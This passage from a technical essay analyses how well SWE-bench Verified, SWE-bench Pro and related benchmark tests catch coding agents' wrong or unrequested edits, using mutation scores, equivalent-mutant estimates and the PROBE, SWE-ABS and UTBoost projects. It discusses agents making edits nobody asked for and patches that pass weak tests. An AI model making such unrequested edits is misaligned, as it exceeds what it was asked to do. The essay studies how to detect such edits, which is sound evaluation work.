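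The 45.6% for older tests is probably the closest substitute for a pass-to-pass score. Like pass-to-pass tests, these tests existed before the fix. But they come from the test files the agent edited, whereas a task's pass-to-pass tests come from the files the developer edited. If the two usually edited the same files, the pass-to-pass score would be near 45.6%. The paper does not report how often they did.

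Another experiment in the same paper used only the pass-to-pass tests, and it removed code instead of mutating it. The procedure went through the code units of each patch and dropped a unit whenever the tests still passed without it, but it never dropped the last remaining unit. Otherwise it could have deleted entire patches, because pass-to-pass tests by definition pass on the original code.

The procedure removed 4,047 code units across 6,724 patches. Of those units, 2,540 (63%) were needed to pass the task tests and probes together, and about one patch in five no longer passed this stronger combined check after the removals.

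These totals allow a rough estimate of how often the pass-to-pass tests blocked a removal. The guard prevented any removals from the 3,781 patches with a single code unit. The other 2,943 patches contained 11,410 code units, of which the procedure kept 7,363. The guard may account for up to one kept unit per patch, so the pass-to-pass tests blocked between 39% and 65% of the removals in these patches.

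That range is weak evidence about unrequested edits. Dropping part of a fix usually moves the program back towards its old behaviour, on which pass-to-pass tests already pass. Many of the test failures may have come from half-finished patches, such as one that calls a function that no longer exists. An unrequested edit moves the program away from its old behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests could be better or worse at detecting that. The experiment does show that pass-to-pass tests are a poor replacement for the full set of task tests.

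Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoLBench*, came closer to separating the two kinds of test on another benchmark, whose 100 tasks ask agents to carry out long design proposals for large systems such as CPython. The researchers had language models write faulty versions of the reference solutions and kept 1,688 that passed all the pass-to-pass tests. The original fail-to-pass tests killed 1,031 of these, or 61%. So the fail-to-pass tests catch many faults that the pass-to-pass tests miss, at least when the fault concerns the requested feature, as all of these did. But Peng and colleagues do not say how many faulty versions the pass-to-pass tests had already rejected, which is needed to calculate a pass-to-pass score.

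### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

There is less evidence for the harder benchmarks that have followed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, sampled 150 of them, had language models write wrong patches that the existing tests would accept, then added tests to reject those patches. They strengthened the tests of 50.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and a similar share of the Pro sample, which suggests that harder tasks don't come with better tests. This method shows how many tasks have a gap in their tests, but it doesn't give a mutation score, which also requires counting the mutants that the tests kill.

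DeepSWE consists of 113 long tasks in five languages, and there appears to be no mutation study of it at all.

Goel and colleagues applied their removal method to developers' patches on all three benchmarks. On average, 86% of the code units in a developer's patch were needed to pass the task's tests on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79% on DeepSWE and only about 49% on SWE-bench Pro. Part of the difference comes from patch size. Half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified have a single code unit, which always counts as needed. Without those patches, the SWE-bench Verified average falls to 73%. Patches on SWE-bench Pro average about 12 code units.

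Even compared with 73%, the SWE-bench Pro tests leave much more of the developers' code unchecked. Mutation scores on SWE-bench Pro may well be lower than 77.1% for that reason, although some of the removable code could be redundant, in which case its removal would not be evidence of weak tests.

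## Mutants that no test can kill, and mutants that repeat each other

Equivalent mutants, which no test can kill, make a raw mutation score too low because the score counts every surviving mutant against the tests. This is a serious problem if the score is supposed to be an upper limit on the share of unrequested edits the tests catch, because the true share may be higher. Redundant mutants, which the same tests kill together, usually make the score too high.

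### How equivalent mutants lower the score

If the tests kill *K* of *N* valid mutants, and *E* of the survivors are equivalent, then

adjusted score = *K* ÷ (*N* − *E*)

Researchers rarely know *E*. According to *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the number of mutants to run, they usually calculate the score as if *E* were zero.

Suppose the task tests kill 75 of 100 mutants, and 10 of the 25 survivors are equivalent. The raw score is 75%, and the adjusted score is 75/90, or 83%. If agents' unrequested edits all change behaviour, and the tests catch them as often as they catch killable mutants (those that some test could kill), then the detection rate is 83%, which is above the supposed ceiling of 75%.

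Some unrequested edits also leave behaviour unchanged, like the renamed variable in the date parser. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 11.5% showed no difference in behaviour. Including such edits lowers the detection rate, just as including mutants that no test can kill lowers the raw mutation score. The adjusted score should therefore be compared with the detection rate for edits that change behaviour.

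### Why no tool can find every equivalent mutant

Consider a function that runs some other program and then returns a number:

```python
def f():
    run(program)
    return 1
```

Suppose a function runs `program` and then returns 1, and a mutant changes the 1 to a 2. If `program` finishes, a test that checks the returned number kills the mutant. If `program` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool that could correctly classify every mutant as equivalent or not could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so equivalence is undecidable in general. Mutation researchers usually credit the result about equivalence to *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing* (Budd and Angluin, 1982).

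Many individual cases are still easy to decide. One sentence was enough to show that the `>=` mutant of `page_slice` is equivalent. But no tool can decide every case, so researchers have to estimate *E* for a large set of mutants.

### Hand-checked samples

The most direct way to estimate how many surviving mutants are equivalent is to draw some at random and study each one. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, took 20 survivors from each of seven Java programs. They labelled a mutant non-equivalent only if they could write a test that killed it. They judged 63 of the 140 (45%) to be equivalent. The share ranged from 25% to 70% across programs, although 20 mutants per program is a small sample. Each mutant took them about 14 and a half minutes on average. In an earlier sample from one program, Grün, Schuler and Zeller (2009), in *The Impact of Equivalent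 Mutants*, found that 8 of 20 were equivalent.

A larger study, *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024), found far fewer equivalent mutants, 215 among the 1,992 it checked from seven Java projects. In each project, between 8% and 24% of the sampled surviving mutants on lines that the tests had run were equivalent. In the median project, an estimated 3% of all mutants, including killed ones, were equivalent.

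Different mutation operators probably explain part of the gap. More than half of the mutants in Schuler and Zeller's sample changed a numerical constant. Of those 78 mutants, 44 were equivalent, compared with 2 of the 12 that negated a condition. Changing a constant often has no effect, for example because the program overwrites the value before using it.

The share of equivalent mutants among survivors also depends on how good the tests are. Kushigian and colleagues give the example of a program in which 5% of all mutants are equivalent. If the tests kill 80% of the mutants, equivalent ones make up 25% of the survivors. If better tests kill 90% of the same mutants, the share rises to 50%. A share measured in one study therefore may not hold for another set of tests.

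Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about how many mutants are unkillable. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) checked 30 of the 165 mutants that two sets of tests had both missed and classified 6.7% of the 30 as unkillable, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 21.3%. People also misclassify mutants. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (2015), by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, cites a 1980 experiment in which testers classified 25 killable and 25 equivalent mutants and were right about 80% of the time.

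### Compilers, kill counts and language models

Papadakis and colleagues automated part of the search for equivalent mutants by compiling each mutant and comparing its machine code with the original program's. Two programs with identical machine code must behave identically, and an optimizing compiler removes many differences that do not affect behavior. On six large open-source programs, the method discarded more than 7% of all mutants as equivalent. On 18 smaller programs, it found about 30% of the 990 equivalent mutants that people had already identified.

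How well the method works depends heavily on the compiler. Kushigian and colleagues tried two versions of it on their 215 equivalent Java mutants, and one found 7 and the other 11. Their own tool, which uses ten rules for common patterns (such as `x*1` becoming `x/1`), found 63. Python's standard compiler does little optimization, so comparing compiled code would probably find few equivalent mutants on SWE-bench. All of these tools give a minimum for *E*.

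A statistical approach starts from the number of tests that killed each mutant. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), a paper on evaluating automated testing tools, credits the idea to Böhme and compares it to estimating how many species live in an area. If a survey saw many species only once, it probably missed others. Similarly, if many mutants died to only one test, further tests would probably kill more. A common estimator is

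undiscovered killable mutants ≈ *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of mutants that exactly one test killed and *f*₂ the number that exactly two killed. In the `page_slice` example, two mutants died to one test and two died to both, so the formula predicts 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 more killable mutant. That happens to be correct, since one of the two survivors was killable and the other was equivalent, but an estimate based on two tests is mostly luck.

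*Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues, 2024) studied twelve estimators of this general kind. All such methods extrapolate from the existing tests, which is a problem for a benchmark task because its tests come from a few files and are not a random sample of the tests someone could write. If none of them calls a function, every mutant in that function survives, and the kill counts cannot be used to estimate how many of those mutants are killable.

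A language model can predict whether two versions of a function behave the same, which takes less human effort than judging by hand, but the prediction isn't proof. If the model also writes an input on which the versions behave differently, anyone can confirm the difference by running both.

Goel and colleagues' probes work in this second way. As a check, the researchers probed 112 blocks that the task tests needed and found a difference in every one. But a probe that finds no difference is weaker evidence. On 388 blocks that the tests did not need, the probes found no difference for 11% with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and 19% with Claude Opus 5.5. If the differences found with GPT-6.1 Sol were real, Claude Opus 5.5's probes missed a real change in at least 8% of the blocks.

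### Correcting the SWE-bench Verified score

In Goel and colleagues' experiment on agents' patches, the task tests killed about 1,513 of 1,962 mutants and missed 449. The table applies several estimates of *E* to those counts to calculate adjusted scores, which Goel and colleagues did not publish.

| Assumption about equivalent mutants | Mutants removed | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.1% |
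| 3% of all mutants, as in Kushigian and colleagues' median project | 58 | 79.5% |
| 20% of survivors | 90 | 80.8% |
| 45% of survivors, as in Schuler and Zeller's sample | 202 | 86.0% |
| Every survivor that no probe or agent-written test killed | 220 | 86.9% |

The last row sets a limit without borrowing a rate from Java programs. The probes and the agents' tests killed 229 of the 449 survivors, which leaves at most 220 that could be equivalent:

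1,513 ÷ (1,962 − 220) = 1,513 ÷ 1,742 ≈ 86.9%

This limit assumes that every mutant a probe killed was detectable, which could be wrong in two ways. First, a probe's output may vary between runs of the same program, for example if it includes the time or a memory address. The probe would then report a difference that the mutation did not cause.

Second, a probe may call a function with inputs that the rest of the program never gives it. Changing `size <= 0` to `size < 0` in `page_slice` matters only for a page size of zero. A probe can pass zero directly, but if the web application rejects zero earlier, no user could notice the mutation. Whether the mutant counts as equivalent then depends on whether equivalence is defined for the function or for the whole application. Kushigian and colleagues allowed only tests that go through a program's public and package-private interface. Under a similar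 rule for Python, a probe that calls an internal helper would not prove that a mutant is killable.

Relying less on the probes raises the upper limit on the adjusted score. With Goel and colleagues' stricter choice of probes, the task tests and probes killed about 1,558 mutants and the agents' tests killed another 91, so the limit is 91.8%. Without any probes, the agents' tests killed 102 of the mutants that the task tests missed, and the limit is 93.7%.

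More probing could lower the limit, because a survivor that a probe kills cannot be equivalent. The existing probes cover only 98 of the 271 tasks. Probes might find fewer gaps per mutant on the remaining tasks, because the 98 are not typical. The researchers wrote probes for code that the task tests did not need, and at least 31% of the mutants in those 98 tasks survived the task tests (148 of at most 485), compared with 23% overall.

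Hand-checking some of the 220 survivors still in doubt would narrow the range. At Schuler and Zeller's pace, checking 100 of them at random would take only about 24 hours. If half of those were equivalent, the adjusted score would be 81.7%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. This margin covers only the uncertainty about which survivors are equivalent. It doesn't include labelling mistakes or the experiment's sampling error, which is about 3.5 points either way on the raw score.

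### Redundant mutants and subsumption

Two killable mutants can measure the same thing. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the compiled mutants with one another and found that at least 21% duplicated another mutant. Many more are redundant in a looser sense, because another mutant subsumes them. One mutant subsumes a second if at least one test kills the first and every test that kills the first also kills the second. If the tests kill the first mutant, running them on the second adds no information.

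The five killable mutants of `page_slice` show how this works. The table adds a third test, which checks that a page size of zero raises an error.

| Mutant | Page 3 (fail-to-pass) | Page 1 (pass-to-pass) | Page size of zero (added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `size <= 0` becomes `size < 0` | passes | passes | fails |
| `page - 1` becomes `page + 1` | fails | fails | passes |
| `*` becomes `/` | fails | passes | passes |
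| `end = total` becomes `end = None` | fails | passes | passes |
| `end > total` becomes `end < total` | fails | fails | passes |

Only the fail-to-pass test kills the division mutant. That test also kills the `page + 1`, `end = None` and `end < total` mutants, so the division mutant subsumes all three. The remaining mutant, `size < 0`, needs a separate test.

Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt introduced minimal mutant sets in 2014 to remove this kind of repetition. A minimal set is a smallest selection of mutants such that any tests that kill all of them also kill every other killable mutant. In this example, the minimal set contains two mutants, `size < 0` and the division mutant. The two original task tests kill only the second, so they score 50% on the minimal set, while their adjusted score on all five is 80%.

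The minimal set depends on the tests used to construct it. A test of page 2 of the same 25 results would kill the division mutant but not the `end = None` mutant, and a test of page 1 of a five-item list would do the reverse. If both tests are added, neither mutant subsumes the other, so the minimal set grows to three mutants and the original tests score 67%. Finding the true minimal set would require knowing the result of every possible test.

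Redundancy usually raises the mutation score because many mutants break a function for almost every input, so nearly any test of the function kills them. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which 9% of the mutants subsumed all the others. Kushigian and colleagues cite a simulation in which tests that were 20% complete could reach a mutation score of 80%. Redundancy can also lower the score, because all of a function's redundant mutants survive if no test calls the function.

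When a score serves as a ceiling on the detection rate, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it, but makes the ceiling less informative. Replacing the ordinary score with a minimal-set score would not fix this. A minimal set gives one subtle mutant as much weight as a whole group of crude ones, but agents might make crude changes far more often than subtle ones. If so, the tests would catch more of the agents' edits than the minimal-set score suggests. Goel and colleagues published totals for each set of tests but not which test killed which mutant, so the amount of redundancy among their 1,962 mutants is unknown.

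### Changes that nobody would want a test for

Some mutants change behaviour that no developer would bother to test, such as the wording of a log message. Google, which shows surviving mutants to its developers during code review, calls these mutants unproductive and tries not to generate them. This makes sense for Google's purpose, because testing the exact text of a log line wastes a developer's time and makes the line harder to change.

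A test could kill an unproductive mutant but not an equivalent one. The boundary between them depends on what counts as behaviour. Kushigian and colleagues did not allow tests based on timing, so in their study a mutant that returns the same values ten times more slowly is equivalent, though it would be a serious fault on a project where speed matters.

Unproductive mutants should stay in the score when the question is whether an agent made changes nobody asked for. An agent that rewords an error message or adds a log line while fixing a date parser has made an unrequested edit, even if nobody would write a test for it. The tests will usually miss such an edit, and the detection rate should reflect that.

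Suppose a study has 100 killable mutants. Eighty change results that developers care about, and the tests kill 72 of them. The other 20 change only the wording of messages, and the tests kill 4. The score is 76% with all the mutants and 90% without the 20 that change only wording. If agents' unrequested edits contain the same mixture and are equally easy to catch, the tests will detect 76% of them. The 90% would apply only if the researcher also excluded wording changes from the unrequested edits.

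## Wrong patches written by language models, and the tests built from them

Mutation operators make small, single changes to code regardless of the program's purpose. A language model can instead read the issue, the developer's fix and the tests, then write a plausible but incorrect patch. If that patch passes the task tests, the tests have a gap, and the researcher can ask a model to write a test that closes it.

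Two projects from 2026, PROBE and SWE-ABS, had language models write wrong patches for SWE-bench Verified. PROBE found variants of the reference patch that passed the existing tests in 77% of tasks, and the new tests from SWE-ABS rejected about a fifth of the agent patches that the benchmark had accepted. These results show that gaps in the tests are common, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary wrong edit would pass, because the researchers asked the models for changes that would pass. Tests written this way can also be too strict and reject correct patches.

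### How PROBE finds a gap and writes a test for it

PROBE is the system in *Probe to Generate*. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, first presented it under the name STING. It handles each of the 500 tasks as follows:

1. It makes faulty variants of the reference patch. It tries each of 32 mutation operators ten times and asks a language model, GPT-5-mini, for ten more variants.
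2. It filters out variants that probably behave like the reference patch.
3. It runs the task tests on the rest and keeps the survivors.
4. It shows the model a survivor next to the reference patch and asks for tests that tell them apart.
5. It keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one survivor fails it.

For `page_slice`, the model might change the developer's condition from `end > total` to `end > total and page > 1`. This variant passes both task tests, which cover page 3 and page 1 of 25 results. But with only five results, it still returns `(0, 10)` for page 1, the bug users complained about. The new test would check that page 1 of five results returns `(0, 5)`.

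Step 2 applies three filters. The first drops duplicates and variants that change only comments, formatting or log messages. The second uses a language model to judge whether each variant is equivalent to the reference patch. The third keeps a variant only if it changes the same files as the reference patch and adds no separate block of changes.

There were survivors in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Model-written variants survived in 380 tasks (76%), but operator mutants survived in only 50 (10%). In total, 1,915 model-written variants and 209 operator mutants survived.

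Some of these survivors may still be equivalent to the reference patch, since the model's judgement isn't proof. A test that distinguishes a survivor from the reference patch is much better evidence. PROBE produced candidate tests for 236 tasks and, after all its checks, kept 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. Anyone can confirm a gap in 42% of the tasks by running these tests, while the 77% figure depends partly on a model's judgement. The true share is probably higher than 42%, because the model may have missed inputs that would reveal other gaps.

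The 10% for operators is surprisingly low. Goel and colleagues tried about seven mutants per task, and the task tests missed 449 of them across 271 tasks. Li and colleagues made up to 320 operator attempts per task but report only 209 survivors across 500 tasks. The figure is even more surprising given the coverage of the original tests. In the 211 tasks with new tests, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patch region, and a test cannot kill a mutant on a line it never runs.

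The third filter may explain this. If an operator changes an old line some distance from the fix, the patch gains an extra block, and the filter discards the mutant. If the filter worked that way, PROBE discarded many of the mutants on lines the developer hadn't changed, which are the most relevant to unrequested edits.

### What the tests were missing

Two of the researchers examined a random fifth of the tasks with survivors, 77 in all, and sorted the gaps into four kinds.

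| Gap in the tests | Share | Example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 55.8% | The test tries one SSL mode, although the fix passes on several SSL settings |
| Part of the fix never runs | 19.5% | The test covers a custom `get_inlines()` method but not the default one |
| Weak checks | 16.9% | The test turns the output into a list, so it can't tell `Page` objects from plain lists |
| Missing environment | 7.8% | The test never runs with a database password already set in the environment |

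A wrong patch from an agent called Trae passed the tests for django-11276. The task was to change the format of the text that `escape()` returns. Another function, `urlize()`, takes escaped text and reverses the escaping before it handles links. The developer updated both functions so that they still matched. Trae updated only `escape()`, and the tests did not detect the mismatch because they checked only what `escape()` returns.

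PROBE found the gap when a mutant of `urlize()` survived the tests. It then wrote a test that sends text through both functions and checks the final link, and Trae's patch fails that test. The agent had left out a necessary edit, so there was no unrequested edit to detect. But the effect was similar to that of a bad unrequested edit, because two functions that used to work together no longer did.

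Li and colleagues then reran the patches of ten leading agents. The new tests rejected 329 patches that the benchmark had accepted, about 8.5% of the total, and the agents' resolve rates fell by between 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points. Of the 329 rejections, 317 came from tests built from the model's variants. In a sample of 66 rejections, 41% came from tests that, like the one for `urlize()`, followed data through several pieces of code.

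### UTBoost, the forerunner

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to strengthen these tests. It used GPT-4o, not mutants, to generate additional tests and ran them on both the reference patch and agents' accepted patches. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 23 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, for a total of 36 different tasks. It also found 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had accepted, but 143 of those were exposed by repairing the code that reads test logs, without any new tests. In one Django task, a test printed its result over two lines, and the log reader recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of the test. A mutation study that uses the same log reader would inherit such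 errors.

UTBoost can find a gap in a task's tests only if an agent has written a wrong patch that passes because of that gap. Mutants avoid this limitation because a researcher can make them for a task that no agent has attempted.

### How SWE-ABS works

Boxi Yu, the first author of *UTBoost*, went on to co-lead SWE-ABS, in which Yu and colleagues combined extra tests with mutants. The first stage aims to make the tests run more of the relevant code:

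1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and writes more tests.
2. It reviews its own tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program traces which lines the changed code depends on and which lines depend on it, within the same function or class. This technique is called program slicing.
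4. A coverage tool lists the traced lines that no test runs, and the model writes tests for them.

A test can run a line without checking what it does, so the second stage adds mutants:

1. An agent writes up to two wrong patches per task. It can run the tests and revise its patch until they pass.
2. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
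3. If a non-equivalent patch passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent patch fails them, the model loosens the tests responsible.

One task from the astronomy library astropy is to make a file reader accept the word "NO", which marks missing data, in any mix of capital and small letters. The developer's fix converts the word to capitals before comparing. The agent's wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no". The tests use only those two spellings, so the patch passes, although a file containing "No" would still cause an error.

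Yu and colleagues call a task strengthened if the new tests reject at least one agent patch that the benchmark had accepted. By that measure they strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). Across 30 agents, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%), and the average resolve rate fell by 14.6 percentage points. The patches date from 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller for newer agents.

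They also strengthened 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%) sampled from SWE-bench Pro. This doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro has weaker tests than SWE-bench Verified, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had solved. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified may include some that none of the 30 agents solved, and those could not count as strengthened.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the method contributed.

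| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| First set of model-written tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines that no test ran | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests built from mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. The mutants added 53 tasks, about a fifth of the total, while better coverage added only eight. The comparison would be more convincing if it included a version that spent the same effort on extra tests without mutants, since some of the gain from the mutants may have come from having more tests.

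### Why these figures are not kill rates

PROBE's 77% counts tasks with at least one survivor, so it rises with the number of variants tried. If the tests kill each variant with probability *k*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* variants survives is

1 − *k*ⁿ

With ten variants and a kill rate of 87%, about 75% of tasks would have a survivor.

Li and colleagues do not report how many variants the tests ran on, which is needed to calculate a mutation score. In many attempts, the mutation operator had nowhere to apply or produced a duplicate, and the filters removed an unknown number of variants.

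Ten model-written variants per task makes 5,000 before filtering, and 1,915 survived, so the tests killed at most about 62% of the variants that reached them. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the task tests killed 77.1% of the mutants. PROBE's prompt includes the existing tests and asks for a variant that is likely to pass them, so its lower kill rate doesn't mean the tests in its experiment were weaker.

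In SWE-ABS, an agent keeps revising each mutant until the tests pass, so a kill rate for those mutants would mostly measure how long the agent kept trying. The choice of mutants also affected the results in *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where tests written by language models detected 71.0% of conventional mutants on average but only 39.8% of mutants made by an agent.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to change a function by accident, and the tests catch 95 of them. An agent that makes one of these changes without seeing the tests will pass them 5% of the time. A model that reads the tests and looks for one of the five changes they miss may pass almost every time, so its pass rate doesn't measure the share of accidental changes that the tests miss.

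Real agents fall between these cases. They do not see the task's fail-to-pass tests, but they can run the tests already in the repository and undo an edit that breaks one. The edits left in a finished patch may therefore be harder to catch than random changes, even though nobody asked the agent to evade anything.

The types of survivor can be a similarly misleading guide to which changes tests miss most often. Changes to conditions make up 52% of PROBE's operator survivors and 54% of its model-written ones, but in Goel and colleagues' experiment, the task tests killed 88.5% of mutants that changed a condition, the highest rate for any type. Such changes may be common among PROBE's survivors because PROBE tried more of them. Seven of its 32 operators alter a condition or a true-or-false value.

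These figures also should not be treated as detection rates because the wrong patches mostly concern the requested change. SWE-ABS discards any mutant unrelated to the issue. It would therefore discard one that changed an unrelated default in the same file, although such a mutant is a good imitation of an unrequested edit. The agent patches that the new tests rejected also mostly concern the requested change. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of them in their ICML 2026 slides, and 46 used faulty logic while 29 fixed only part of the problem.

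### When a new test is too strict

When a model writes tests from one reference patch, the tests may require the developer's incidental choices. For example, `page_slice` might be called for page 4 of 25 results when that page doesn't exist. The developer's version returns `(30, 25)`, with the start after the end, while another correct fix might return `(25, 25)`. Python produces an empty page from either pair, so a user would see no difference, but a test that expects `(30, 25)` would reject the second fix.

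Yu and colleagues found a real example in the testing tool pytest, which crashed when displaying a parameter made of raw bytes. The developer's fix shortens the displayed value to at most 42 characters, and one of the generated tests required the output to fit that limit, which the issue did not require. The test could reject a fix that used the display function's default limit of 240 characters, even though that fix would also stop the crash.

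Sometimes it's hard to say whether a test is too strict. In another Django task, the developer must pass a database password through an environment variable. The reference patch first converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches do not. SWE-ABS added a test that uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail it. Yu and colleagues treat those patches as wrong because environment variables must be text. One could also argue that the test is too strict, because the request, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords.

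As a safeguard, UTBoost relies on people to review every disagreement between the reference patch and an agent's patch. PROBE rewrites the reference patch in 11 ways that should not affect behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and drops any test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model then screens out tests that look tied to one implementation. The two checks removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests (23%).

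The rewriting step catches only some kinds of over-strict tests. Every rewritten version of `page_slice` would still return `(30, 25)` for page 4, so the over-strict test would pass on all of them. Catching this test takes either a correct solution that behaves differently from the developer's or a judgement about what the issue requires.

To check the result, Li and colleagues examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches by hand. They report that all 66 were wrong, though they mention one ambiguous case. If that patch was in fact correct, 1.5% of the sample was wrongly rejected, with a 95% interval that reaches about 8%. The interval would be wider if it allowed for the same test rejecting several agents' patches.

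After SWE-ABS's automatic checks, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found over-strict tests in 53 of them. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the 500 include many tasks in which the new tests rejected no patches. Excluding the 53 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened 206 tasks and rejected 1,683 patches. If the tests for each of the 53 had rejected at least one patch, about one in five of the tasks with any rejections (53 of 259) had an over-strict test.

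Yu and colleagues repaired those tests by hand and included the repaired versions in the published totals of 251 tasks and 2,184 patches. Tasks whose tests needed this repair account for 501 of the rejections, or 23%.

SWE-ABS has few alternative correct fixes to try, which is a more likely cause than the models' votes on equivalence, since those votes agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 mutants. SWE-ABS makes at most two mutants per task, and the prompt asks for wrong ones, so equivalent mutants appear only by accident. In a matplotlib task, the model described a change to how grid lines behave, but its patch differed from the developer's only by a missing comment. A mutant like that can't reveal that a test is too strict.

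The three projects can be compared on five agents that had the same starting scores in both 2026 papers. The table shows how many percentage points each agent lost under each set of tests.

| Agent | UTBoost | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 1.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 1.2 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
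| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.6 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 0.6 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

SWE-ABS takes away about twice as much as PROBE, presumably from the same patches. SWE-ABS may have found more real gaps, or it may still contain more over-strict tests. Someone would have to examine the patches that only SWE-ABS rejects to find out.

### OpenAI's audits of the original tests

Tests written by developers can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

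The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often fail, although the technology news site The Decoder reported it as the rate for the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct work are likely to be more common in those tasks, so the rate is probably much lower among the other 362. According to The Decoder, the faulty tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task never described.

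OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce original fixes, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. This could hide some over-strict tests, because an agent that reproduces the developer's patch may pass a test that requires the developer's arbitrary choices, even though a correct independent solution could fail it.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and reported that frontier models' pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. For each task, the audit's pipeline examined models' attempts, task information and records of failures to flag likely grading flaws.

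These audits and the SWE-ABS results are consistent. OpenAI started from tasks that models failed and found tests that were too strict, while Yu and colleagues started from patches that passed and found tests that were too weak. One test can have both faults. For example, it might require a helper function to have the name the developer chose, yet never check what the function returns for unusual inputs.

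### Where strict tests are safer

The risk of rejecting a correct patch depends on which behaviour the test checks. For `page_slice`, compare the results before and after the developer's fix:

| Input | Base commit | Reference patch | What a test can reasonably require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 of 25 results | `(0, 10)` | `(0, 10)` | the same result |
| Page size of zero | `ValueError` | `ValueError` | the same type of error |
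| Page 3 of 25 results | `(20, 30)` | `(20, 25)` | a page that ends at 25 |
| Page 4 of 25 results | `(30, 40)` | `(30, 25)` | an empty page |

In the first two rows, the developer fixed the bug without changing the result. Other code may already depend on that result, so changing it usually needs a reason. A test can therefore require the old result with little risk of rejecting a good solution.

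In the last two rows, the old result no longer shows what the correct result is. Only the reference patch gives a precise answer, and it is one developer's solution to a request that may allow several. A careful test writer has to take the expected result from the issue, and issues are often vague about cases like page 4.

Researchers could sort generated tests by running them on the base commit. Tests that pass there and on the reference patch check behaviour that the developer kept, so they can be strict. If a test fails on the base commit, researchers need to check whether the issue supports what it requires. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report how many of their new tests fall into each group, although both had what they needed to sort them.

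Strict tests of old behaviour can still be unfair. The old program may have printed a memory address or returned items in an arbitrary order, and a good fix may change either. An agent may also interpret the issue more broadly than the developer did. In the date-parser example, it might return `None` for a string of spaces as well as for an empty string. Even if the base commit and the reference patch both raise an error on spaces, someone who reported trouble with blank dates might welcome the change.

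How strict a test should be also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The agent's type check in the date parser returns `None` for a number, where the old code raised a `TypeError`. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the patch fixes the issue might reasonably accept this change, but a researcher counting unrequested edits would want a test that expects the `TypeError`.

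## Code outside the patch and the reach of pass-to-pass tests

An agent can edit any file in a repository, but the mutation studies on SWE-bench Verified changed only the lines of a patch or the functions around them. If an agent edits code further from the patch and the task tests don't run that code, they will almost never detect the change, however carefully they check everything else.

Running more of the developers' tests has limited benefit. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) reran accepted patches against every test file in the repository, and 7.8% of the patches failed. Tests generated to expose differences in behavior showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developer's fix, and most of those had passed the full suite.

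### Four conditions for exposing a change

The last of the three conditions for killing a mutant is that the difference reaches an output the test checks. This combines two conditions, because a wrong value can reach an output that no assertion checks.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, presented a way to estimate three probabilities for any section of a program: that it runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation). Li and Offutt later added a fourth condition, revealability, in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017). It requires the test to check a part of the output that is wrong. (*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) credits the same refinement to Ammann and Offutt.)

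The `page_slice` function shows how an edit can fail each condition. Its fail-to-pass test requests page 3 of 25 results, with ten to a page, and its pass-to-pass test requests page 1.

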